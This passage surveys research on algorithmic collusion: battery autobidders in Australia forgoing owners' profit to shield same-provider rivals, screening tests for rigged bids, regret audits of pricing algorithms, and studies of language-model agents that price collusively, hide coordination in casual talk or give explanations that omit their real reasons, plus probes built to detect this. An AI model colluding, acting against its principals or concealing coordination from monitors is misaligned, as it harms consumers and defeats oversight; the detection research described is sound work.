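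Owners may also hold back power for their own benefit. RenewEconomy's *Charge, discharge, dominate* describes battery owners increasingly using the same tactics as owners of large fossil-fuel fleets to push up prices. An owner that also has a gas plant, for example, could gain from a high price even if its battery sells less. Eschenbaum addresses this with the placebo test, because an owner who only wanted a high price would have no reason to favour batteries with the same software.

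The bids could also reflect a cost that the model leaves out, such as one from a warranty that limits how much a battery can discharge. For Fluence, an extra cost of $8 to $28 per MWh, depending on the provider's share, would explain the bids just as well as concern for rivals does. Eschenbaum considers most of these costs too high because they exceed $11, the most that his estimates of stored energy's value changed when he varied the settings of his calculation. But that figure shows how precise his calculation is, not how large real warranty or contract costs are, so an omitted cost could still explain the Fluence result.

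For Tesla, the required cost is $16 or $59 in two of the four ranges. In the other two, no cost would be high enough, because some of the missed gains would not have required the battery to discharge more. Eschenbaum treats this as decisive evidence against hidden costs, but it is also slightly puzzling, because the withholding he describes is supposed to lose owners money by making them sell less. Gains without extra sales must come from somewhere else, perhaps from the owner's other batteries or from errors in the model.

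Hindsight is a less convincing explanation. If bids looked like mistakes only because nobody knew what the price would be, the effect should be strongest for bids made long before the auction. Eschenbaum found the opposite. For Tesla, counting rivals' losses explained 19.8% of the squared missed gains for bids changed in the last 15 minutes, and none for bids made more than an hour ahead.

### What it costs buyers

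To estimate the cost to consumers, Eschenbaum compared the actual price with what the price would have been if one owner had made its most profitable change. The median difference was $1.28 per MWh, about 1% of the typical price in the auctions he tested. He multiplied the differences by the electricity used in each region and scaled the result up to a year. The total was about $5.5 million, with $3.1 million due to Tesla's software and $2.4 million to Fluence's.

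Eschenbaum considers the estimate conservative because it changes only one owner's bid at a time, and prices could fall further if all the owners stopped holding back. The calculation also leaves out how other sellers might change their bids in response to a lower price. Developers plan to connect several times as much battery capacity as he studied, so the total could grow quickly if the same providers keep their shares.

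### Do the batteries' owners lose?

This study comes closer than other market evidence to showing agents acting against their own principals. The autobidder appears to give up some of its owner's profit when taking it would hurt a competitor that uses the same provider. Among bids changed in the last 15 minutes, 43% of the changes tested on Tesla-run batteries and 35% of those tested on Fluence-run batteries would have increased the owner's profit.

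But owners also benefit when other batteries hold back. Eschenbaum separately examined cases where a change would have made the owner money but cost the provider's other clients more than the owner gained.

| Provider | Profit owners gave up per year | Profit kept by other owners with the same provider |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | $21,900 | $42,700 |
| Fluence | $12,200 | $22,100 |
| Both | about $34,000 | about $65,000 |

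For every dollar an owner gave up, other clients of the same provider kept about $1.90, so the owners gained as a group. If two owners took turns holding back, each would give up $10 once and receive $19 once, ending up $9 better off than if neither had held back.

An owner could earn even more by switching to software that maximizes only that owner's profit. The owner would recover the $10 and still receive the $19 as long as the other owner's battery kept holding back. Members of a collusive arrangement usually have this temptation to cheat, but here the owner has delegated the decision to software that keeps to the arrangement. If the owner left and the provider's share fell below 30%, all the batteries might stop holding back, and the owner would lose the $19 as well.

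Whether a particular owner gains depends on how often its battery holds back and how much it sells when others do. Eschenbaum reports totals for each provider, not for each owner, so some owners may be subsidising others. An owner that rarely sells when prices are high would gain little from holding back. Owners as a group also receive only a small part of the $5.5 million that consumers pay, because every power plant in the region gets the higher price.

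A provider could have its own reason to favour the group. Eschenbaum mentions that Tesla normally takes a share of the revenue its software earns. If it received the same percentage from both owners in the example, it would gain whenever one gave up $10 so that the other could keep $19. The provider would then be an agent with several principals and an interest of its own. A similar result could arise unintentionally if, for example, a provider tested new versions of its software on all its clients' batteries and kept the one with the highest total profit. The bids don't show which of these happened, if either did.

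Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) describes the company as a supplier of technology and services, not a market participant. Fluence has also argued that bidding systems in this market differ fundamentally from pricing algorithms elsewhere, and that market participants are ultimately responsible for their bids. An owner could therefore be responsible for a bid that it didn't write and that reduced its profit.

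Dissatisfied owners can change providers. RenewEconomy counted 15 companies selling autobidders in this market in 2021, and WattClarity argues that new ones can enter fairly easily. But an owner would first have to notice the loss, and Eschenbaum had to reconstruct the whole auction to estimate it.

### A shared provider is not a set of independent agents

The rent and battery studies are about competitors that use the same software provider. That provider designs the software, may see data from all its clients and can choose an objective that covers all of them. It does not need threats, signals or a long period of learning to coordinate them. The mechanism is different in the simulations with Q-learning sellers and the experiments with language models, where each agent has its own objective and can influence the others only through its prices or messages.

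Where researchers could compare providers, they found little sign of coordination between them. Calder-Wang and Kim found no statistically significant coordination between YieldStar and LRO, and grouping batteries with different providers explained their bids less well than grouping batteries with the same provider. These results don't rule out tacit collusion between independent programs, but they don't support the idea that it is widespread. The German duopolies might be an example of such collusion, if the stations used different suppliers. Musolff's repricers do influence competitors that use other software, but people designed their resetting strategies to do so.

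Two shops whose assistants run on the same language model fall in between. The assistants may make similar choices, as batteries with the same forecasts do, but the company that supplies the model does not normally set the shops' prices or instruct the assistants to maximise the shops' joint profit. The battery results would apply more directly if one vendor ran the pricing agents of many competing shops and adjusted them to raise the shops' total profit.

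## Detecting collusion from prices and bids

Eschenbaum's test of the Australian batteries depended on unusually complete data. Competition authorities usually start with much less, perhaps a list of prices or the bids for a few hundred public contracts, and often have no suspect. To decide where to look, they use screens, which are statistical tests that flag markets or bidders whose behaviour looks collusive.

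Harrington (2004), in *Detecting Cartels*, treats screening as a first step. Once a screen has flagged a market, a competition authority tries to rule out innocent explanations by accounting for costs and demand before it builds a case that could convince a court. According to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), screens rarely provide enough proof on their own, and authorities mostly use them to decide which cases to open.

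Competition authorities have found most cartels through leniency programmes, which offer a lower penalty to a member that confesses. But leniency applications fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020, so authorities have good reason to look for cartels themselves. In a 2016 survey, 15 of 27 authorities were doing some screening for cartels.

### Likely markets and suspicious conduct

Structural screening means looking for markets where collusion would be easy, using conditions from the theory of repeated games: few sellers, similar products, visible prices, stable demand and high barriers to entry. Harrington doubts that this works well, because even among markets with two firms, identical products and steady demand, he expects most to have no cartel. He adds that the Dutch competition authority reportedly uncovered collusion in the shrimp industry this way, but that cartels may have been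 unusually common in the Netherlands.

A behavioural screen looks for conduct that competition doesn't easily explain.

| Conduct | How a cartel could cause it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prices hardly vary | Members avoid renegotiating when costs change, or try not to alarm buyers | Stable costs |
| The price level changes abruptly | The cartel forms or collapses | A merger, a new competitor or a change in costs |
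| Bids don't follow costs | Firms that have agreed to lose have no reason to calculate carefully | Poor data on costs |
| Bids move together even after an adjustment for costs | Firms set their bids jointly | A shared subcontractor |

None of these signs is universal. Prices at frozen perch auctions varied less during collusion than after it was discovered. But in the chemical industry, prices varied less during collusion in the lysine cartel and more in the citric acid cartel. Price wars of the kind Green and Porter described also make a cartel's prices more variable.

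To test for a break in the price level, an authority should base the date on an event outside the price data, such as the founding of a trade association. If it picks the date by looking for a jump in the price chart, it can mistake an ordinary fluctuation for a break. Cartels also tend to raise prices gradually, so collusion may not show up as a jump.

Bids that don't reflect costs can be stronger evidence of collusion. From 1957, asphalt suppliers all bid 10.25 cents a gallon for contracts with Oklahoma's highway department, while they charged an average of 6 cents in other states. Delivery within Oklahoma cost at most 2.48 cents a gallon. No supplier undercut the others, though any of them could have won more contracts by bidding 10.24 cents and still kept at least 7.76 cents after delivery.

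Harrington advises against screening for high profit margins, because patents, distinctive products and customers who don't shop around also produce them, and he thinks these causes are far more common than cartels. A sudden rise in the margin is harder to explain without collusion.

### Two tests for rigged bids

Bajari and Ye proposed two widely used tests in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (2003). The tests apply to auctions in which firms submit sealed bids for a contract and the lowest bid wins. They use public information about each firm's costs, such as its distance from the site and how much other work it has.

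- **Conditional independence:** After an adjustment for this information, the unexplained part of one firm's bid should be unrelated to the unexplained part of another's.
- **Exchangeability:** Firms should respond to costs in the same way. If two firms swapped distances and workloads, they should also swap bids.

Suppose two road builders, A and B, bid for the same six contracts. Bids in this market are typically 100,000 francs plus 1,000 for every kilometre between the firm and the site. The table compares the bids this formula predicts with the actual bids, in thousands of francs.

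| Contract | A: predicted | A: actual | A: difference | B: predicted | B: actual | B: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 116 | +6 | 125 | 130 | +5 |
| 2 | 120 | 116 | −4 | 130 | 127 | −3 |
| 3 | 105 | 107 | +2 | 120 | 124 | +4 |
| 4 | 115 | 109 | −6 | 140 | 133 | −7 |
| 5 | 130 | 134 | +4 | 135 | 137 | +2 |
| 6 | 125 | 123 | −2 | 145 | 144 | −1 |

Whenever A bids more than distance predicts, so does B. The correlation between the two columns of differences, ρ, is 0.945. For T shared contracts, the test statistic is

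t = ρ × √((T − 2) ÷ (1 − ρ²)) = 0.945 × √(4 ÷ 0.107) ≈ 5.8.

With six contracts, chance alone would produce a value above 2.78 or below −2.78 only 5% of the time, so the pair fails the test of conditional independence. The firms may have agreed on their bids, but they may instead have used quotes from the same subcontractor, or both noticed that some sites had difficult ground.

The pair could instead fail the exchangeability test. Suppose A still adds 1,000 francs per kilometre, but B has agreed to lose and adds only 100, because its exact bid no longer matters. If the standard error of the 900-franc difference is 300, the difference is three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The full test compares the firms' responses to several cost measures at once.

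Bajari and Ye applied their tests to 138 highway maintenance contracts in three American states. Of the 23 pairs of large firms that had bid on the same contracts often enough to test, four failed the test of conditional independence, but three of those pairs bid against each other only two or three times a year. One other pair failed the exchangeability test. That left two suspicious pairs, both including the same firm. Courts had punished this firm for bid rigging some years earlier, and its partners in both pairs had paid damages for colluding with it.

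Even so, Bajari and Ye concluded that the firms were almost certainly competing. They had asked industry experts what profit margins were normal, and models of collusion predicted very high margins far more often than the experts thought plausible. Harrington points out that if the experts had worked out the usual margins by assuming that the firms competed, their answers would favour a finding of competition.

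### A cartel that passed as competition

*Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) applies both tests to a known cartel. From January 1999 to March 2005, seventeen road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino rigged nearly every contract under a thirteen-article written agreement. They met every week, chose a winner for each contract and agreed on the bids. Members controlled most of the canton's asphalt supply, so a firm that cheated risked losing access to asphalt.

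The researchers compared 183 tenders from the cartel period with 40 from the following year, when the firms competed. After adjusting for distance, workload, season and differences between firms, they estimate that the cartel raised prices by at least 45%, and by around 90% under some methods.

All the pairs in the cartel period were colluding, so a perfect test would have flagged all of them and none of the pairs in the competitive period. The table shows the actual results. The corrected figures account for pairs being flagged by chance when researchers test many.

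| Pairs that failed | During the cartel | After the cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence | 17 of 103 (17%) | 4 of 47 (9%) |
| Conditional independence, corrected | 2 of 103 (2%) | 1 of 47 (2%) |
| Exchangeability | 34 of 103 (33%) | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| Exchangeability, corrected | 18 of 103 (17%) | 10 of 26 (38%) |

The exchangeability test flagged a larger share of competing pairs than of colluding ones. The 54% is a rough figure, because many of the competing pairs had met in only five to ten tenders, and all six pairs that included one particular firm failed. But even if the true rate were much lower, the test would hardly have separated the two periods. Of the 103 colluding pairs, 56 passed both tests, 43 failed one and 4 failed both. (These counts come from the pair-by-pair results. The study's summary table swaps the first two.)

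The first row might have been more useful to an authority deciding only whether to investigate the market. Chance would produce about five failures among 103 pairs, and there were 17. However, 16 of the 17 pairs that failed had a negative correlation, meaning that one firm tended to bid unexpectedly high when the other bid unexpectedly low. This would be expected if a chosen winner bids low and the others protect it, but the calculation can also produce it. Each bid is measured against the average for that contract, so if one bid is above the average, others must be below it. With about six bids per contract, this alone would produce an average correlation of around −0.2.

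### Why bids that follow costs look innocent

The Ticino cartel looked competitive because its rules kept bids in line with costs. Each firm had to calculate its own bid in full before the meeting. The members then chose the winner largely by workload and distance, which also determine who can do the work most cheaply. Losing firms had to be able to justify their bids item by item, and no two could submit the same amount.

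The simplest way to beat both tests is to calculate honest bids and raise them all by the same percentage. Suppose A's honest bid is 110,000 francs and B's is 125,000. If both add 45%, they bid 159,500 and 181,250. A still wins, and both firms now add 1,450 francs per kilometre instead of 1,000, so they pass the exchangeability test. The unexplained parts of their bids also grow by 45%, which leaves the correlation between them unchanged, so the inflated bids are independent if the honest ones were.

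The Ticino firms did not follow this method exactly, but the result was similar. Firms closer to the site were more likely to bid lowest, and closer losers tended to rank higher. Imhof and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model to tell the winning bid in each tender from the runner-up. It was right about 70% of the time when it used the firms' costs, but only 55% when it used measures of whose turn it was to win.

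Other tests are more expensive to evade. Around Cincinnati, dairies that rigged bids to supply schools charged less in distant districts than in nearby ones, although delivery cost more, because they faced real competition further away. To hide this pattern, they would have had to lower their nearby bids and give up profit, or raise their distant bids and lose contracts. Harrington makes a similar point about tests that look for sudden changes in the price level. A new cartel can avoid attention by raising its price slowly, but it gives up profit in the meantime.

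Imhof and colleagues think simpler screens, based on how the bids in each tender are distributed, would probably have exposed the Ticino cartel. An independent cost estimate might also have helped. During the cartel, the lowest bids were close to or above the canton engineers' estimates, apparently because the engineers based their estimates on earlier bids. After the cartel collapsed, the lowest bids were about 30 percentage points below the estimates.

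### Most alarms are false

Even a fairly good screen produces mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose an authority screens 1,000 markets, of which 20 are collusive. The screen detects 60% of collusive markets, so it flags 12 of the 20. It also wrongly flags 5% of competitive markets, or 49 of the 980. Only about one in five of the 61 flagged markets is collusive, and the screen misses the other eight collusive markets.

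The table shows what would improve these odds.

| Change | Collusive markets flagged | Competitive markets flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| The false-positive rate is 1% | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| 100 of the 1,000 markets are collusive | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| A structural screen first selects 200 markets, including 15 of the 20 collusive ones | 9 | 9 | 49% |
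| Flagged markets must also fail a second, equally good screen | 7 | 2 | 75% |

The last row assumes that the two screens make unrelated mistakes. An unusual cost that the authority doesn't know about could cause errors in both, and the second screen would then add little. The stricter procedures in the last two rows also miss more cartels.

Testing pairs of bidders adds to the problem. Ten bidders form 45 pairs. If each innocent pair has a 5% chance of failing and the results are independent, an authority that opened a case whenever a pair failed would investigate about 90% of markets with ten innocent bidders.

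Such a screen can still be useful. Investigating the 61 flagged markets would uncover 12 cartels, while finding as many by choosing markets at random would take about 600 investigations. But a flag by itself is weak evidence against any particular firm.

### No competitive period to compare with

Pricing agents make several of these methods harder to use. A comparison like the one in Ticino needs data from a competitive period or place as a benchmark. Harrington notes that no such benchmark exists if a cartel covers the whole market and the data come only from the time of the cartel. Pricing agents could create the same problem without a cartel, because language-model agents can raise prices so quickly that a market that has used them from the start may never have had a competitive period.

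If people set the prices before, investigators can check whether prices changed abruptly when firms adopted the agents. But prices can also change then because the software responds better to demand, as happened with American rents. Nearby markets are a poor benchmark if they use the same agents.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) suggests that an authority calculate the missing benchmark by simulating how learning algorithms price when they compete and when they collude, and then compare real prices with both. This may be practical for Q-learning sellers, but a simulation of language models would also have to reproduce the firms' prompts, because prices depend so much on the prompts' wording.

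Machine-learning screens must be trained on known episodes of both collusion and competition. *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* (Harrington and Imhof, 2022) describes screens that the Swiss competition authority trained on data from construction cartels. For pricing agents, the main source of labelled examples so far is simulation, and a screen trained on simulated sellers may not detect collusion among real ones.

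Familiar warning signs of collusion may also be less reliable. In Lee's single-model markets, a screen for stable prices would have flagged most of the Claude and Gemini runs, but also at least four DeepSeek runs that had settled near the competitive price. It would have missed every GPT run, because their prices were high but never settled.

### No meetings to find

When a screen flags human bidders, investigators can look for evidence that the bidders met. In Ticino, they found the bidders' written agreement. If two agents have learned to keep prices high by watching each other's prices, there may be no message to find and no employee to confess. Investigators then have to rely on economic evidence, which is usually not enough in court. Harrington also concedes that economic theory offers little help in distinguishing explicit from tacit collusion by their effects on prices.

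In a note for a December 2025 meeting, the OECD suggests that authorities may need to assess how a firm designed and supervised its system instead of relying only on evidence of intent. It adds that AI agents make it harder to decide who is responsible for the result.

Bid documents may also become less useful as evidence of collusion. Brazil's competition authority has a tool called Cérebro that searches public tenders for suspicious patterns, including similar wording in rival bids, because bidders who copy each other's paperwork have probably been in contact. But if rival firms use the same language model to write their bids, similar phrases could appear without any contact.

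### Correlation from a common model

Two copies of a model may produce correlated prices simply because they react alike, but the test of conditional independence treats any unexplained correlation as suspicious. Xu, Wu and colleagues measured the size of this effect in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026). They ran twenty models from nineteen developers under three different prompts each, which gave them 60 agents. The agents bid for simulated orders over 200 rounds without communicating. The researchers then removed the part of each bid that the features of the order could explain and checked whether the remainders were correlated.

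| Pairs of agents | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one model under different prompts | +0.053 (95% interval: 0.030 to 0.078) |
| Two different models | +0.0001 |

So a common model leaves a faint trace. By a standard calculation, an authority would need about 2,800 shared auctions for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.053. By comparison, the two Ticino firms that met most often during the cartel shared 93 tenders in six years. The effect also varied between developers, from −0.05 to +0.17.

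These figures are for a low temperature (0.3), the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At 0.6 and above, the correlation between copies was close to zero. The figures also depend on the authority knowing everything the agents knew about each order. With only two of the six features, the correlation rose to 0.110 for copies and 0.023 for different models, so an authority with poor data would overestimate coordination.

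The larger obstacle is that ordinary bidders can be far more correlated than these copies. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 24 days of auctions on Ethereum, a public network that records transactions in blocks. In these auctions, specialised firms assemble blocks and bid to have theirs added next. The 39 bidders in the data do not use language models to bid.

Many pairs of bidders moved almost in step. In some pairs, both bidders were the same operator using different identities, which is lawful. After the researchers removed the same-operator pairs they could identify, a screen with a 5% false-positive rate still needed a threshold of +0.81. The threshold fell to +0.50 when they also removed pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same moments, which they assumed share equipment. If some of those pairs are competitors, the threshold should be higher than +0.50.

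More data would not solve this, because the bidders really do move together, whatever the reason. For 55 pairs that had met at least 3,000 times, using about thirty times as many auctions lowered the correlation that 5% of pairs would exceed by chance from 0.15 to 0.03. The correlation that 5% of pairs actually exceeded fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

A screen with a threshold of +0.50 would miss a correlation of +0.053. If the authority lowered the threshold enough to catch it, the screen would flag many unrelated bidders. Ethereum may be an extreme case, because its bidders react to the same fast-moving information. The right threshold for each market has to come from that market's own data. Some of the remaining pairs may also have colluded, which would have raised the threshold and helped to hide them.

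Xu and colleagues prove that testing each bidder's history separately can miss coordination that shows up only in how several bidders' bids relate to each other. They recommend instead counting a market's independent decision-makers, which is a matter of market design.

A company could adapt the test of conditional independence to cases where one agent checks another's work. It would test whether the two agents make mistakes on the same tasks more often than the difficulty of the tasks explains. As with bids, agents that share a model could show this pattern without colluding.

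The company can inspect and rerun its own agents, which gives it one advantage over a competition authority. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) describes the range of access an authority might have, up to the complete code, price histories and training data. That much access would probably make collusion easier to detect, but firms want to keep this information confidential, so regulation has to specify how much an authority may see.

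## Detecting collusion by examining the agents

Prices and bids show what agents did but rarely why. An investigator with access to the agents can also examine a seller's own records, which may show that it kept passing up profit. If the agent is a language model, the investigator can inspect its written reasoning and internal computations too.

### Auditing a seller's records

Harrington suggested in 2018 that authorities could read a pricing algorithm's source code or run the algorithm on test inputs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) raises problems with both methods. The code of a neural network reveals little about how it will price, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations it might face. A firm could also hide collusive behaviour from the test, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

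They propose auditing records of real sales instead. For every round, the seller keeps:

- the probability with which its algorithm would have charged each possible price
- the price it actually charged
- the quantity it sold

The auditor uses these records to estimate the seller's calibrated regret, which is the average amount per round the seller would have gained by swapping each price for the best alternative. The auditor doesn't need the code or the rivals' prices.

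The records contain sales only at prices the seller charged, so the audit relies on the seller occasionally trying other prices at random. Suppose a seller charges 1.61 in a random 2% of rounds and wins 59% of buyers when it does. The auditor counts each of those rounds as 0.59 ÷ 0.02, or 29.5, and every other round as 0. Over many rounds the average is 0.59, the share of buyers the seller would have won by always charging 1.61.

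In the original version, the seller had to give every possible price some chance of being used. With 15 possible prices and a minimum chance of 1% each, it could meet this requirement by choosing a price at random in 15% of rounds. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped the requirement. For a price the seller never used, the auditor assumes the highest sales that the records allow, which are the sales at the nearest lower price the seller did use. If the seller used no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought.

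The seller therefore has to demonstrate that it competes. In the four-seller market, a seller that charged the competitive price of 1.33 in every round would fail, because its records could not rule out that 1.32 would have won every buyer. Language-model agents could easily have this problem. Lee's Gemini and Claude agents soon almost stopped changing their prices, so they would probably fail at any price level unless their owners made them try different prices.

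The decision itself takes four steps:

1. The auditor estimates the seller's regret at every unit cost it considers plausible.
2. It takes the lowest of these estimates.
3. It adds a margin for error, which is larger if the seller experimented less.
4. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level, r.

A sufficient number of rounds for this test is

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p ÷ r)² × (1/π + 1)²,

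where k is the number of possible prices, p the highest of them, α the accepted chance of error and π the smallest probability with which the seller uses any of its prices. With 15 prices up to 2.10, a target of 0.075, a 5% chance of error and a π of 1%, T is about 33 billion. At one price every 15 minutes, that would take more than 900,000 years.

The formula gives a number of rounds that is always enough, but far fewer may be sufficient. The 2025 study got usable estimates from a million rounds in a simulation with 19 prices. A million rounds would still take about 29 years at one price every 15 minutes, but only about 12 days at one price per second. Hartline and his co-authors therefore recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent sales.

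### The audit in the four-seller market

When all four sellers charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each has a regret of 0.154, because it would earn that much more per round by charging 1.61. With a target of 0.075, the limit is 0.15, so each seller fails.

This result depends on the seller's costs, because extra sales are worth less when costs are higher. The table shows what an auditor would calculate from the same prices and sales at different assumed costs.

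| Assumed unit cost | Most profitable price if rivals stay at 2.05 | Regret from charging 2.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (true) | 1.61 | 0.154 |
| 1.10 | 1.65 | 0.117 |
| 1.20 | 1.70 | 0.084 |
| 1.40 | 1.81 | 0.033 |
| 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.006 |
| 1.75 | 2.06 | almost 0 |

If the auditor accepts a cost of about 1.75, the monopoly price looks perfectly competitive. The seller can pass with a much smaller error. With a limit of 0.15, its estimated regret is only just above the limit, so a cost slightly above 1 would bring it below, before allowing for the margin of error. A stricter limit of 0.05 would require nine times as much data, and the seller would still pass if the auditor accepted a cost of 1.35.

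A seller that should fail can pass even if nobody lies about costs. In the 2025 simulation, two Q-learning sellers used their true costs of 0.10 and 0.20. They mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost, the first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012, twice the study's example limit of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.30, the estimate fell to about 0.003, so the seller would have passed.

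Hartline and colleagues therefore want authorities to investigate each market and narrow the range of plausible costs. They also suggest requiring suppliers of pricing software to record the costs their clients enter. In the four-seller market, an auditor who could establish that the cost was at most 1.10 would calculate a regret of at least 0.117, well above the stricter limit.

### What passing or failing means

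A seller can fail the test because it prices badly. Lee's GPT agents would probably fail for this reason, since they often earned less than they would have under competition. Hartline and colleagues accept such failures because good pricing algorithms are readily available, and a firm that wants to make money has little reason to use a bad one.

A seller can also fail the audit because it correctly expects that cutting its price would start a price war. Some learning algorithms take such reactions into account, but Hartline and colleagues consider these algorithms unsuitable for pricing because they can settle on prices that no seller would choose if it took its rivals' prices as given. Judge Breyer, by contrast, asked in a 1988 American case how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. The audit offers a way to measure compliance with such an order, but it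 remains debatable whether firms should have to comply.

One algorithm passing the audit is also weak evidence about the market as a whole. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' example of high prices without threats, a learner with negligible calibrated regret would pass and only its rival would fail, so the auditor has to examine both. Hartline would require low calibrated regret from every learning algorithm in a market.

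The audit deliberately allows correlated prices. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week, so they can all charge more then without colluding. But Xu and colleagues prove that an audit lenient enough to pass honest sellers whose bids contain some noise can also pass sellers that coordinate.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

Language-model agents can explain in writing why they chose a price. If an agent wrote that it was keeping its price high to avoid a price war, an investigator might not need to reconstruct its regret. Such an explanation is useful only if it matches what the agent does.

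In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested this with nine models in two-seller markets and eight of those models in three-seller markets. All the sellers in a market used the same model. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw the previous prices and its own cumulative profit, wrote out its reasoning and chose a price. One prompt set the goal of maximizing long-run profit. Another added that a lower price might attract customers from competitors.

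Lee and Park compared the reasoning with behaviour in two ways.

- **Structural faithfulness:** Does the agent describe what its prices actually depend on? In the two-seller markets, another language model extracted claims such as "my competitor's price affects my profit". Statistical tests on the prices, sales and profits then looked for the same relationships. A score of 1 means that the two sets match completely.
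- **Intent faithfulness:** Does the agent price as competitively as it claims to? A word search classified each explanation as competitive, cooperative or neutral. The price counted as competitive if it was clearly below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was clearly above and neutral otherwise. The intent gap measures how much the two sets of labels differ over a run, from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap.

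The table shows averages over both prompts. Both faithfulness measures are for two sellers.

| Model | Δ, two sellers | Δ, three sellers | Structural faithfulness | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
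| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 captured almost the full monopoly profit, and its stated intentions closely matched its prices. GPT-5 described the influences on its prices more accurately than any other model and also kept profits well above the competitive level. Neither had an obvious reason to hide anything. An agent instructed to maximise profit can openly explain why it is avoiding a price war, so customers can end up paying more even when its reasoning is honest.

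Lee and Park conclude that reading agents' reasoning cannot be the only safeguard against collusion. Their results support the narrower claim that a mismatch between reasoning and behaviour is a poor warning sign. They did not test how well a person or program could spot collusion by looking for cooperative plans in the reasoning. This method might have worked reasonably well, because the models with the highest Δ generally had the smallest intent gaps, and the models with openly available weights, most of which priced below the competitive level, never used cooperative language. Lee and Park also say that a regulator could identify the Claude models' coordination from their reasoning alone.

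The paper also reports a weak negative correlation between Δ and structural faithfulness, but its own results give a positive rank correlation of about 0.5. With nine models, the positive correlation could easily be due to chance. Either way, the more collusive models were not clearly less faithful.

The intent measure can't distinguish two sellers that both stay at the monopoly price from two that both stay at the competitive price, because it compares a seller's price with its rival's and counts both cases as neutral. The structural measure works badly when prices barely change, because a statistical test can then find little influence from rivals, even if the agent watches them closely and says so. In one typical three-seller run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds.

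An explanation can also leave out the real reason for a choice. Lee and Park cite experiments by Chen and colleagues, who inserted hints into questions and found that reasoning models that used the hints mentioned them less than 20% of the time. A better test is to change the text and see whether the price changes, as Fish and colleagues did with their agents' notes about price wars.

Messages between agents are no easier to interpret. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that programs monitoring a conversation often miss agents that recognise each other as partners through ordinary talk about their work.

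### Reading a model's internal activations

Before a language model produces a word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise from these numbers whether a model is, for example, deceiving its user. Rose and colleagues trained probes to recognise collusion and built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test them on four models with publicly available weights.

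In the training scenarios, four agents form a committee that discusses a question and votes between two options. In half of the 100 runs, two of the agents first get a private channel and instructions to steer the vote towards the worse option while hiding their coordination. The probe learns to distinguish the colluders' activations from those of honest agents, and gives each agent a score.

The operator then has to decide from four scores whether the group contains colluders. The table uses invented scores to illustrate two of the five methods that Rose and colleagues compared.

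| Group | Agents' scores | Highest score | Average of top two minus average of bottom two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colluders | 2.1, 1.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| No colluders, but a topic that raises every score | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Four colluders | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Using the highest score helps when a colluder stands out, but an unusual topic can cause a false alarm. Subtracting the lower scores prevents this if the operator knows how many colluders to expect. The subtraction fails when every agent colludes, because no honest agents remain for comparison. A third method feeds several features of the scores, such as their average and spread, into a classifier. The other two methods use the activations themselves: one trains a classifier on all four agents' activations, and the other measures how similar those activations are.

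Rose and colleagues tested the probes in two new settings without retraining them. The first consisted of 72 runs of tasks such as sabotaging a code review, manipulating a share price or slanting a news story. In the second, two agents cheated at blackjack. One counted cards and hid the count in casual conversation at the table, and the other used the count to decide how much to bet.

The accuracy measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On new committee scenarios, AUROC was 1.00 for all four models. In blackjack, the best method for each model reached 0.99 to 1.00. A Claude Sonnet model that read the blackjack transcripts caught only 11 of the 20 collusive runs, even when given examples from the probes' training data. In the more varied tasks, the probes did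 clearly better than chance, but no single method was best on all of them.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. When Rose and colleagues set the false-positive rate at 1%, the best method caught only 38% of collusive runs in the varied tasks on Llama-3.1-70B. If 20 of a company's 1,000 projects involved collusion, such an alarm would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 10 honest projects. The 1% rate is uncertain because the test included only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would have put the rate near 3%.

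Combining evidence from several interactions could help. Suppose the scores in each interaction are three times as likely if the agents are colluding as if they are honest. After five interactions, the combined scores are 243 (3⁵) times as likely. If the operator raises an alarm only once this ratio reaches 100, it will falsely accuse at most 1% of honest groups, however long it keeps checking. This guarantee depends on knowing how likely the scores are in honest groups. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested the approach on a large scale.

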